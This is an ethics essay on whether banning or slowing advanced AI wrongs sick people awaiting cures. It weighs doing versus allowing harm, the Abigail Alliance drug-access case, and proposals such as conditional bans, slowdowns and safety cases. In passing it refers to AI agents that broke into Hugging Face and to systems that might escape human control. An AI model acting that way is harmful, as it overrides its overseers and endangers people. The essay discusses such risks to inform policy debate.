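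Unruh's restriction still leaves opponents of AI with a strong objection. A launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone greatly increases a healthy six-year-old's risk of an early death. The same launch might reduce that risk for a man with a month to live, so he couldn't object on this ground.

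## Whether halting AI wrongs the people who need its benefits

A man with a month to live may see advanced AI as his best hope and may well object to a halt. Some supporters of AI accuse those who want to slow it down of killing people like him.

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that an AI would have prevented, if people had not stopped it from existing, "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). His examples, which TechRadar reprints, include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

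Matthew Barnett, a researcher who opposes pausing AI, writes that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by even a decade, it could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today.

The journalist Kelsey Piper also takes the harm of delay seriously, but she draws a different conclusion. She notes that five million families bury a child under five every year. She expects advanced AI to do the work of hundreds of millions of brilliant medical researchers, compared with the tens of thousands the world has now. When she wrote this in 2023, her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted developers to slow down, because the world might never recover from a catastrophe.

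A critical article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The point about medicine is fair if a halt covers only the most powerful general systems and exempts medical tools. But Piper expects the largest gains to come from systems that can do everything a human scientist does, and a halt would stop those systems.

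### How many deaths a delay could add

Barnett's figure is too high. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years. A ten-year delay couldn't cause a billion deaths at that rate, even if AI ended death altogether on the day it arrived.

The real cost depends on how many deaths the cures would eventually prevent. Suppose D people die each year now, and L people would still die each year once the cures had spread. A ten-year delay moves the whole decline from D to L ten years later, so the number of deaths it adds is

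10 × (D − L)

This holds however slowly the cures spread. If AI eventually cut deaths by half, from 62 million a year to 31 million, the delay would lead to about 310 million additional deaths. If it cut them by a tenth, the figure would be about 62 million. Annual deaths will rise as the world's population ages, but the delay would lead to a billion additional deaths only if annual deaths reached 100 million and AI could prevent all of them.

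A ten-year halt in AI might also delay cures by less than ten years. One reader of Piper's argument noted that scientists designed the Covid vaccines very quickly, but testing and distributing them took much longer. If hospitals already had more promising drugs than they could test, a year without new ones would set patients back by less than a year. Researchers would also find some of the cures during the halt.

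Even so, a long halt could lead to tens of millions of deaths, and its supporters should admit this as openly as Piper does. But Andreessen's charge is murder, and we can't tell from the number of deaths who, if anyone, killed these people.

### Killing, failing to help and blocking help

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Philippa Foot asks who started the sequence of events that caused a death. If I poison your drink, I started the sequence, and your death comes about through my agency. If you are dying of a disease and I don't help, I only allow a sequence that began without me to continue.

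Foot connects this difference to two kinds of rights. People have rights against interference, and they sometimes have rights to goods or services, for example because of a promise. It usually takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding help. She thinks it would plainly be worse to murder someone for the money to buy a winter coat than to buy the coat instead of giving the money to Oxfam. If every preventable death is a form of murder, as Andreessen's wording suggests, the person who buys the coat would seem to be a murderer too.

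"Halting AI" can mean any of four acts. A developer might stop its own work or withhold a cure it already has. A state might ban everyone from developing advanced AI, and citizens might campaign for such a ban.

A developer that stops its own work at most lets people die. It didn't cause their diseases, and it leaves other researchers free to look for treatments. In an online debate about Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence, one participant compared this to a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure. Patients may be angry with her, but they can't sue her. A comment defending this view granted that a patient could sue a surgeon who stopped halfway through an operation, but denied that people could sue over discoveries a scientist never made. The surgeon has taken on a particular patient, who gave up other chances of treatment by agreeing to the operation.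 A developer would be in a similar position only if it had made a commitment, for instance by accepting a cancer charity's money to finish a particular project.

Withholding a finished cure is much worse than halting new AI systems, though both are ways of letting people die. Foot discusses an example from James Rachels in which a child drowns in a bathtub. In one version a man pushes the child's head under the water, and in the other he finds the child drowning and does nothing. Rachels thinks both are equally bad and infers that the difference between killing and letting die never matters. Foot agrees about this case but rejects the inference. We owe children care, so failing to save this child can be as bad as killing it. In other cases it is permissible to let someone die but wrong to kill them. A company that withheld a cure for no good reason would be like the man who watches the child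 drown, but a halt to new AI systems doesn't require anyone to withhold a finished cure.

Judging a company is harder when it takes away help it is already giving. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* examines such withdrawals, and Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012) explains his main examples. A man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the man's enemy drags the net away, the enemy kills him. If the firefighter moves the net because two other people are jumping from another building, he only lets the man die. On McMahan's account, removing a protection counts as letting someone die if the person removing it provided it and it either isn't working yet or needs that person's continued help. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

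Suppose a company's AI system calculates each patient's dose of a life-saving drug every morning, and the company shuts the system down. By McMahan's test, the company lets the patients die, because it was still providing the help. If the patients had bought devices that worked without the company, and the company disabled those devices remotely, it would be harming the patients. Woollard would ask who the protection belonged to and would reach the same verdicts.

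But letting someone die can still be wrong. Woollard imagines that the net's owner moves it only because the heat might damage its expensive frame, and she accepts that many people would call this murder. A developer that stops its work should therefore keep such a service running or hand it over to somebody who will. The exception is a system that is putting everyone in danger, because a developer that shut it down would be more like the firefighter who moves the net to save two other people.

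### When a state blocks the rescue

Barnett's complaint is mostly about laws. A state that bans advanced AI uses force to stop other people from helping the sick, which goes beyond declining to help them itself. In the same online debate, an opponent of a pause asked what we would say about someone who prevented an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. We would surely say that the gunman had harmed the patient, not merely failed to help.

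Woollard reports that several philosophers, including Matthew Hanser, think such cases need their own category. Hanser argues that preventing someone from being saved is a way of doing harm and infringes the same kind of right as killing. Yet he thinks it is no harder to justify than letting someone die. Suppose a rock in the road would stop a runaway car before it went over a cliff, and rescuers must move the rock to get medicine to five people. On Hanser's view, if the rescuers may let the driver die to save the five, they may also move the rock.

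He adds that I prevent your rescue only if it was on its way. The gunman prevents a rescue, since the surgeon was about to operate. A legislature that bans the next generation of AI systems may or may not be preventing one, because nobody knows which cures those systems would have found, or when.

This uncertainty weakens the patient's complaint but doesn't remove it. Opponents of advanced AI think a 5% risk of catastrophe can wrong people even though no particular person is sure to die. So they can't dismiss a patient's complaint that a ban has cut his chance of surviving by 5% just because he might have died anyway.

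Some may doubt that it matters whether a ban kills the sick, blocks their rescue or lets them die. McMahan has such doubts himself. In a passage reproduced in *doing and allowing*, a collection of quotations, he imagines a choice between killing one person and letting two die. He asks whether how a person acts on one occasion could really matter more than all the extra life that would be lost. But if he is right to doubt it, Andreessen can't accuse anyone specifically of murder, and would have to compare the lives that would be lost through a halt with those that might be lost through a launch, which could kill everybody.

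Citizens who campaign for a ban don't block anything themselves, but that isn't a complete defence. As Foot observes, having someone killed seems just as bad as killing him, so if a ban would wrong the sick, people who knowingly pressed for it would share the blame. But campaigners only offer reasons, which legislators and voters can reject, and patients can campaign on the other side. If the ban is justified, campaigners wrong the sick only if they use wrongful means, such as lying about the risk.

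### The officer on the track

One of Foot's cases is easy to extend to someone who stops a rescuer, which she doesn't discuss. In it, we are racing in a jeep to save five people from the rising tide. If we hear on the way that another man is in danger elsewhere, we may leave him to die, because we can't save both him and the five. But if he is trapped on the narrow track ahead of us, and we can reach the five only by driving over him, Foot thinks we must let the five drown. For the same reason, she thinks nobody may make a life-saving substance by a process they know will poison a bystander with its fumes, even if the poisoning is only a side effect.

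Now suppose the driver is willing to run the man over, but a police officer blocks the track and the five drown. The officer has prevented their rescue by force, as the gunman did, but he hasn't wronged them, because they had no claim to a rescue that the driver had no right to carry out. The gunman wronged the patient because the surgeon was entitled to operate. If the surgeon had been about to take a heart from an unwilling donor, we would thank the man who stopped him.

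The harm from AI is only a risk. Suppose nobody is trapped, but a hundred campers are asleep beside the track, and there is a one-in-20 chance that the jeep will crash into the camp and kill them all. The officer may still stop the jeep. If the chance were one in many millions, he should wave it through, and if he didn't, the five would have a very serious complaint against him.

So whether the officer wrongs the five depends on whether the driver may take that route. Similarly, a ban on AI breaches a claim of the sick only if developers may impose the catastrophic risk, which is what the two sides disagree about. Supporters of AI can't settle that disagreement by citing the claims of the sick, because they would first have to show that developers may impose the risk, and showing that would already settle it.

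This also holds for someone who believes that saving enough lives can override a strict duty. If the jeep could save a million people, perhaps the driver would be allowed to risk the camp. The officer would then have to let him pass, but only because the driver would be entitled to go.

Unlike an armed passer-by, the officer has the authority to close a road. Kant allows a state to use coercion to prevent injury, but it doesn't follow that private citizens may break into a laboratory to stop its work. The officer also has to check the brakes before he acts. He has an excuse if he checks carefully and is mistaken, but not if he blocks the track because he dislikes jeeps.

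### A right to the cure

Supporters of a halt sometimes answer that nobody has a right to research that hasn't been done yet. If all the world's cancer researchers became violinists, patients would be worse off, but they couldn't accuse the researchers of taking something that belonged to them.

This is a good answer to a patient who demands that somebody invent a cure for him, but not to one who asks only that the state let willing researchers work on it. The second patient claims a right against interference, which someone can have without a right to be helped. I have no right that my neighbour drive me to hospital, but if she offers, others mustn't stop her. As the officer's case shows, though, this right covers only help that the helper is entitled to give, so others may stop my neighbour from driving me if she is drunk.

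The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a similar claim in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007). The Alliance, an organisation of terminally ill patients and their supporters, wanted access to drugs that had passed only the first phase of human testing, which usually involves 20 to 80 people. It said the full process took nearly seven years for an average drug and that the government's restrictions amounted to a death sentence. A majority of a three-judge panel first recognised a constitutional right to such drugs, but the full court then rejected it, by eight votes to two according to SCOTUSblog.

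The Alliance relied partly on an old rule that a person may not intentionally prevent someone from giving another the aid he needs to avoid death or injury. This rule is close to the example of the surgeon and the gunman. The court replied that the rule protects *necessary* aid, and that nobody had yet shown the drugs to be safe, let alone effective. The Alliance also appealed to self-defence, since people may take great risks to fight off an attacker. The court answered that taking an unproven drug isn't a reasonable use of force against anybody.

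The sick have a weaker case against a halt in AI than the Alliance had against the drug rules. The drugs existed and doctors had given them to people, whereas the AI systems that might find new cures don't exist yet. More importantly, the Alliance's members wanted to risk only their own lives. Many people think they should have been free to do so. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients with life-threatening diseases take such drugs without the regulator's permission. Someone who supports that law because they object to protecting people from their own choices can still support a halt in AI, since a halt protects people from risks that others choose to take.

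Judge Judith Rogers, who dissented, accused her colleagues of confusing whether a person has a right to try to save her own life with whether the government has a strong enough reason to limit that right. A government may be justified in limiting a right that people really have. So even if halting AI were justified, the sick could still have grounds for complaint, and they might have a claim to some help in place of what they lost.

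International law comes closer to recognising a claim to the benefits of research. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". It also commits states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. A patient could reasonably say that a ban on AI conflicts with both.

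The committee that monitors the treaty explained this right in its General Comment 25 of 2020. It holds that states should make the benefits of science available without discrimination and protect people from its dangers. It endorses the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a threat of unacceptable harm even before scientists are certain of it, but warns that precaution should not stand in the way of beneficial research. A state may restrict the right only by law and for the general welfare. The restriction must also be proportionate, and if several measures would work, the state must choose the least restrictive one.

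The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so patients there couldn't use it to challenge a ban. As a moral standard, the right supports the sick in demanding that a halt be no broader than necessary. It doesn't entitle them to scientific progress that endangers everyone else, because the people in danger have rights under the same treaty, including a right to health.

### Whether a halt uses the sick

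The Kantian argument against halting AI is that a halt sacrifices some people for the safety of others and so treats them merely as means. One way to test this is to imagine that the sick, who need AI's benefits, didn't exist. If the halt would then fail, they were probably being used as means to it.

Foot mentions a case that fails the test. Doctors deliberately let a beggar die so that they can use his body for a medical procedure that will save many lives. Without him, they would have no body to use. They don't start the fatal sequence, but Foot thinks they still do wrong because they are aiming at his death.

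A halt to AI doesn't use the people who need its benefits, since it would protect people just as well if nobody were ill. Likewise, the officer on the track doesn't use the drowning people when he blocks the jeep going to save them, because he would have blocked it wherever it was going.

A government could use sick people to bring about a halt. Suppose it held back a finished cancer drug from a foreign country until that country signed a treaty banning advanced AI. The threat would work only because people there were dying, so the government would be using them as hostages, and this would wrong them even if the treaty were excellent.

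Other readings of Kant are less favourable to a halt. Under Onora O'Neill's test of possible agreement, a dying man might be unable to agree to a principle of stopping research that could save him. But a healthy farmer might also be unable to agree to a principle of risking his life. If the test rules out both halting and launching AI, it can't help anyone choose between them. Under Derek Parfit's test of rational consent, the answer may depend on whether the dying man cares about anyone who will outlive him.

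The test is also limited, because people can wrong others without using them. If an official forgot that the sick existed and closed every medical laboratory along with the dangerous ones, he wouldn't be using anybody, but he would still show an appalling disregard for the lives of the sick.

### Gambling with other people's lives

A launch of advanced AI with a 5% chance of killing everyone is as dangerous to the sick as to anybody else. Some patients may have less time to lose, but a woman whose disease will take twenty years to kill her has a great deal to lose, and so do patients with young children. One man who had thought about the question while his wife was dying wrote online that he still favoured caution, even though people like her wouldn't benefit. So we can't assume that patients as a group want to take this risk.

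Many people who need the benefits of AI might want it launched despite the risk, and they might be quite reasonable. By Bostrom's way of counting, somebody with very little time left to live should accept a risk that would be absurd for a teenager. If a launch endangered only the people who chose it, their willingness would do much to justify it.

People can give up only their own claims. A patient in an ambulance can tell the driver to go as fast as he likes, and if they crash into a tree, the patient can hardly complain. But he can't give the driver permission to hit pedestrians. If every seriously ill person in the world signed a petition for an immediate launch, the developer would have their consent but not everyone else's.

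By the same principle, healthy people can agree to give up their own share of AI's benefits in return for safety, but they can't declare on behalf of the sick that the loss doesn't matter. A majority might be entitled to impose a halt, but it would still have to consider the people who would lose the most from it.

### What a halt owes to those who lose by it

The officer was right to stop the jeep, and he still has to look for another way to help the five, such as radioing for a boat. Anybody who knew about them would have some reason to do so, but his is stronger because he took away their best chance.

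When governments quarantine people, they already accept something like a duty to support those who bear a burden for others. A traveller who may be carrying a deadly virus has to stay in a room for two weeks to protect other people, and it would be unfair to leave her without food as well. Halting AI isn't exactly comparable. A cancer patient would lose a hope of treatment rather than his freedom to go outside, and unlike the traveller, he endangers nobody. That makes it even more unfair to leave him to bear the loss alone.

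The healthy should pay most of that cost, because they gain most from a halt. If the halt prevents a catastrophe, someone with sixty good years ahead of her keeps those years, while someone with one year left keeps very little. If the healthy ask the people who benefit least to wait, it is fair to ask the healthy to pay higher taxes for medical research and care.

A government that halted AI could not compensate each patient individually, because nobody could show that an AI system that was never built would have cured that patient, so it has to help the sick as a group. It should at least keep existing treatments going, including any that depend on AI systems it considers safe. It should also spend heavily on safer ways of finding the cures it has delayed. Patients who will die before any cure arrives need other help, such as good pain relief and a place in trials of existing drugs.

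The government also owes it to the sick to tell them honestly roughly how many people may die because of the halt, and why it thinks the risk justifies this. They have the most right to know, and an official who promised them that nobody would die because of the halt would be lying.

### When a halt would wrong the sick

Suppose the officer keeps the track closed even though the campsite is empty. The five then drown and the closure protects no one, so his decision is a terrible wrong, close to the gunman's. Halting AI would be similarly needless if its danger were as remote as the dangers people routinely accept from each other.

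A halt could also be needless even when the danger is real. If there were a second track through the same camp, and closing the first only sent a more reckless driver down the other, the officer would delay the rescue without protecting anybody. Bostrom worries that a pause might similarly move the work to less careful developers. If officials had good evidence that their ban would do this, they couldn't use the dangers of AI to justify the ban's harm to the sick, because the ban wouldn't reduce those dangers. This applies less to a developer that stops its own work, since it may refuse to endanger people even if its rivals continue to do so.

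A halt that was right at first can also become wrong. If the campers leave in the morning, an officer who never checks again will be blocking an empty track by noon. The American drug regulator's power to halt trials shows how to avoid this. According to the *Abigail Alliance* judges, it can place a "clinical hold" on a trial when safety concerns warrant one. Some patients in the trial may lose their last chance, yet few people would call the regulator a murderer. The regulator must have a safety reason for the hold, however, and continuing it for years after researchers had dealt with the problem would be indefensible.

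Officials who halt AI should therefore set dates for reviewing the decision and say in advance what evidence would lead them to lift the halt. The standard must be one developers could meet. The risk from AI will never be zero, so a government that demanded proof of perfect safety would be imposing a permanent ban while calling it a pause. It might have reasons for a permanent ban, but it would have to explain them openly to people waiting for treatment.

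Finally, the officer would wrong the five if he also turned back a helicopter. It wouldn't have come near the camp, so the danger to the campers gives him no reason to stop it. A law that banned all medical uses of AI because some AI systems are dangerous would wrong the sick in the same way. The drug rules at issue in *Abigail Alliance* were less sweeping. They let the regulator allow patients with a serious or immediately life-threatening disease to use an unapproved drug if no satisfactory alternative existed, a controlled trial was under way, and the maker was actively seeking approval. The regulator could still refuse if it saw no reasonable basis for thinking the drug worked, or if the added danger to the patient was unreasonable.

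A law against dangerous AI could make similar exceptions. The drug regulator asks whether a treatment is too dangerous for the patient, who has chosen it, but officials deciding whether to exempt an AI system would also have to ask whether it was too dangerous for everyone else. If a system could help the sick and posed only a remote risk to others, stopping it would breach the claim the sick do have, that nobody should block help others are entitled to give them.

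## Ways to pursue the benefits without the catastrophic risk

The two duties conflict only if developers can't help the sick without endangering everyone else. By late 2026, AI had produced enough medical results to test, at least roughly, whether that is so.

A specialised system does one sort of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. A frontier general model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can read papers, write code and run long projects in almost any field. It matters which kind of system produced each result, because the catastrophic risk comes mainly from more powerful successors to the general models.

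### A drug from specialised systems

Rentosertib is one of the first AI-designed drugs to do well in a randomised trial. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers used AI to pick out an enzyme that promotes scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. This took about 18 months, though *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that this is the industry's own figure. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

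After a safety test in 78 healthy volunteers, researchers in China tried the drug on 71 patients. They randomly divided the patients into four groups, three on different doses and one on a placebo, and treated them for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. In the group on 60 mg once a day, the amount of air that patients could blow out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 ml. On the placebo it fell by 20.3 ml, as *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports. The smallest change that makes a real difference to patients is about 80 ml. A few patients had side effects, including liver problems and diarrhoea.

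That is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether anyone lives longer. Still, the researchers got this far without having to build a system that might escape human control.

### Discoveries by general models

General models have also produced results, though none has yet led to a drug that has reached trials like rentosertib's. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, which can be a first step towards a drug. The models succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the findings haven't been peer reviewed.

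The following month Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had loosely instructed Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, until one found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes, and Amodei suggested that it might be a new way to edit them. Nobody has shown what it does, including whether it edits genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, called the results very interesting but preliminary.

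Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published, but had told Claude key findings while using it to write code and draft papers. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on any users' transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Outsiders can't easily check this, but NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

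Whoever deserves the credit, the discovery did not require a more dangerous AI model. If Mestre's team made it first, university scientists did so with AI as an assistant, although they took much longer. If Claude found the system independently, an existing model was enough. A supporter of building more powerful AI could still say that if today's models can do this in 21 hours, better ones will do far more.

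### Whether specialised tools are enough

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of powerful technologies, says in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing problems. Its head, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system, and that tools lacking at least one of the three could provide most of what people want from AI. The drug rentosertib fits this view, because the AI systems behind it could choose a target and design a molecule but couldn't have broken into another company's computers.

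More powerful systems might also add less than their supporters expect, because discovery is only the first part of making a drug. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) says the whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years. If AI eliminated the three to five years of early discovery, 5 to 12 years would remain. Researchers would still have to test the drug on people, and manufacturers would still have to make enough of it. A system that produced a thousand promising molecules in a day would mostly add to the number waiting for trials.

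But much of science isn't a single task that can be handed to a tool. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, predicts how proteins fold. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic calls that achievement "incredible" but says general agents offer something different because they can work with a team throughout the scientific process. The enzyme search supports his view, since its instruction didn't mention repeating patterns and a tool built to find known kinds of pattern might have missed this one.

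Ageing is the hardest case for specialised tools, because it affects nearly every organ at once. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on medicine stopping ageing altogether, and a drug that blocks one enzyme in scarred lungs does far less. Understanding how so many processes interact may require far more general systems.

General systems might shorten trials too. Buntz reports an Anthropic announcement that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time for writing up clinical studies from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. But this saves weeks in a process that takes years. Researchers testing a treatment for ageing would still have to follow people for a very long time or find an early sign that reliably predicts a long life.

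Developers can probably do a great deal for people with particular diseases without imposing the catastrophic risk, but it is much less clear that they can end ageing this way. This is a problem for opponents of advanced AI, because longer lives are most of the case for accepting a large risk. But developers are not therefore obliged to take that risk, because the duty to help others leaves them a choice of means, and they may be able to build the general systems later and more safely.

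Specialised tools aren't automatically safe either. Someone who can design a protein to treat a disease may also be able to design one for a biological weapon. For this reason Anthropic blocked protein design on its most capable model at the time, Claude Fable 5, while it worked on a way to give vetted users access. A tool that only designs proteins could be misused in the same way, even though it could hardly escape human control.

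### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

This proposal leaves researchers free to fulfil the wide duty with AI tools, and it takes the strict duty seriously by requiring both safety and strong public support. But strong public support can fall short of everyone agreeing. Overruling the people who objected would be hard to defend if the risk of catastrophe were 5%, but much easier to defend if scientists agreed that the risk was remote. The signatories don't say how many scientists make a consensus or which countries' people must agree.

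Some danger would remain during the ban, because it covers only superintelligence. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent.

The number of deaths the ban adds depends on how long it lasts. Of the 62 million deaths a year, the only ones due to the ban are those that the banned systems would have prevented and safer medicine would not. If superintelligence would eventually cut deaths by a tenth beyond what safer medicine could achieve, each year of delay would add about 6 million deaths. If the two conditions took 20 years to meet, the total would be about 124 million.

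In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter law in the US Congress. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A permanent ban is harder to justify than a conditional one, because it would keep blocking help to the sick even if superintelligence became safe. The bill's definition of superintelligence may also be too broad. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarizes it as including systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might cover general models that scientists already use.

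### A slowdown of a year or two

Amodei wants developers to keep building, but more slowly. In his September 2026 essay, he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from today's models.

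On the same assumption that AI would cut deaths by a tenth, this slowdown would add 6 to 12 million deaths. That is a terrible loss, but the slowdown could easily save more lives than that. Even if AI would prevent every death, cutting the risk of killing everyone from 5% to 3% would on average make up for a two-year delay.

A remaining risk of 3% would still breach the strict duty. A slowdown satisfies that duty only if developers must also stop when the extra time hasn't made their systems safe enough. Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because developers ought to show first that the risk is remote.

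Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly deal with this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. They might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. About 10 to 15 million people die of all causes in that time, though AI could save only some of them.

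Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that testing models one by one can work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to letting uncertain tests justify a launch, but a weaker one to having tests at all, since a regulator could refuse every model whose safety it couldn't establish.

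Amodei mainly seeks the agreement of other companies and of governments. He also writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slowdown would give the public more time to debate it. But he doesn't make further development depend on what the public decides.

### Building under safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strict duty requires. The delay lasts only as long as the developer needs to gather the evidence, so it may harm the sick less than a ban or a general slowdown would.

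The evidence for AI safety isn't good enough yet. OpenAI admits that it can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is that AI developers can't learn how to prevent extinction by studying past cases, as aircraft engineers do with crashes.

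OpenAI also judges its own decisions. Its safety advisers may review them and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but the people who would bear the risk have no part in them. At the end of November the company proposed common thresholds that developers could cross only after showing adequate safeguards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to check that companies comply and sets no penalty if they don't.

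Safety cases would fit the strict duty much better if independent experts judged them and developers had to show that the combined risk from all their systems was remote. A developer who couldn't show this would have to stop. A safety case that strict might work much like the conditional ban, but wouldn't require public support.

| Proposal | Risk that remains | Whose agreement it seeks | Added deaths if the delayed AI would cut deaths by a tenth |
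|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ban | Dangers from AI below superintelligence, and whatever risk scientists later accept | Scientists and the public | About 6 million for each year of the ban |
| Slowdown | Unknown, though Amodei expects it to be much smaller than now | Companies and governments | About 6 to 12 million for one to two years |
| Safety cases | Unknown, and dependent on the developer's own standard | The developer's own safety bodies, and perhaps other companies | About 0.5 million for each month of review |

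### The less careful competitor

Developers often reply that if they hold back, somebody worse will build the same thing. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is one version of this. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company gives this as a reason for common standards. Governments haven't made restraint easier. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

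A hired killer can't defend himself by saying that another man would have taken the contract. If a strict duty lapsed whenever someone else was ready to break it, it wouldn't protect a person whom two others were willing to harm.

But what other people do can change how an act affects those at risk. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a fuel tanker through a village, and nobody can stop the tanker from leaving. A sober driver takes his keys and drives the tanker herself. She exposes the villagers to some danger without asking them, but each of them is safer than if he had driven, and so has good reason to accept what she does. The strict duty still applies, but she plausibly doesn't breach it. If she let him drive and followed in a second tanker, she would only add to the danger.

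A careful AI company resembles the driver who takes the keys only if its system replaces a more dangerous one. Say a careless company's system has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a careful company's has an independent 2% chance. If the careful company replaces its rival, the risk falls to 2%. If both build, the risk is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%

The careful company would then have to make its rival safer as well. It would reduce the total risk only if its influence cut the rival's risk from 5% to below about 3.1%.

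Amodei's claim is that Anthropic influences its rivals, not that it will replace them. He says other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But Anthropic didn't need to build a more dangerous model to admit evaluators. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some influence without being in the lead.

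Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. If they all build because somebody less careful would otherwise do so, each will find its rivals building too, partly because they reasoned the same way. Kant's question about what would happen if everyone acted on a principle is useful here, though it doesn't settle how large the risk is.

The worry about authoritarian states is more serious, because a government that built powerful AI first might use it to dominate everyone else. Protecting people from this could justify exposing them to some risk, provided that building AI reduced the overall danger to them and there were no safer way to protect them. Amodei himself supports another form of protection, keeping advanced chips from China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make the objection fairly weak. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an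 indefinite pause that bound everyone, and suspects he wouldn't. If Mowshowitz is right about that, competition can't be Amodei's main reason for continuing.

A government that bans AI, unlike a company that stops its own work, needs good reason to think rivals elsewhere won't build it instead. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

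Companies that would like to hold back but fear their competitors have good reason to support laws that bind everyone. UA.News reports that Amodei agrees only a law can ensure widespread compliance. But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI points out that Anthropic's lobbyists had by then promoted only one federal bill. It would have restricted the government's power to block a dangerous model unless the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm.
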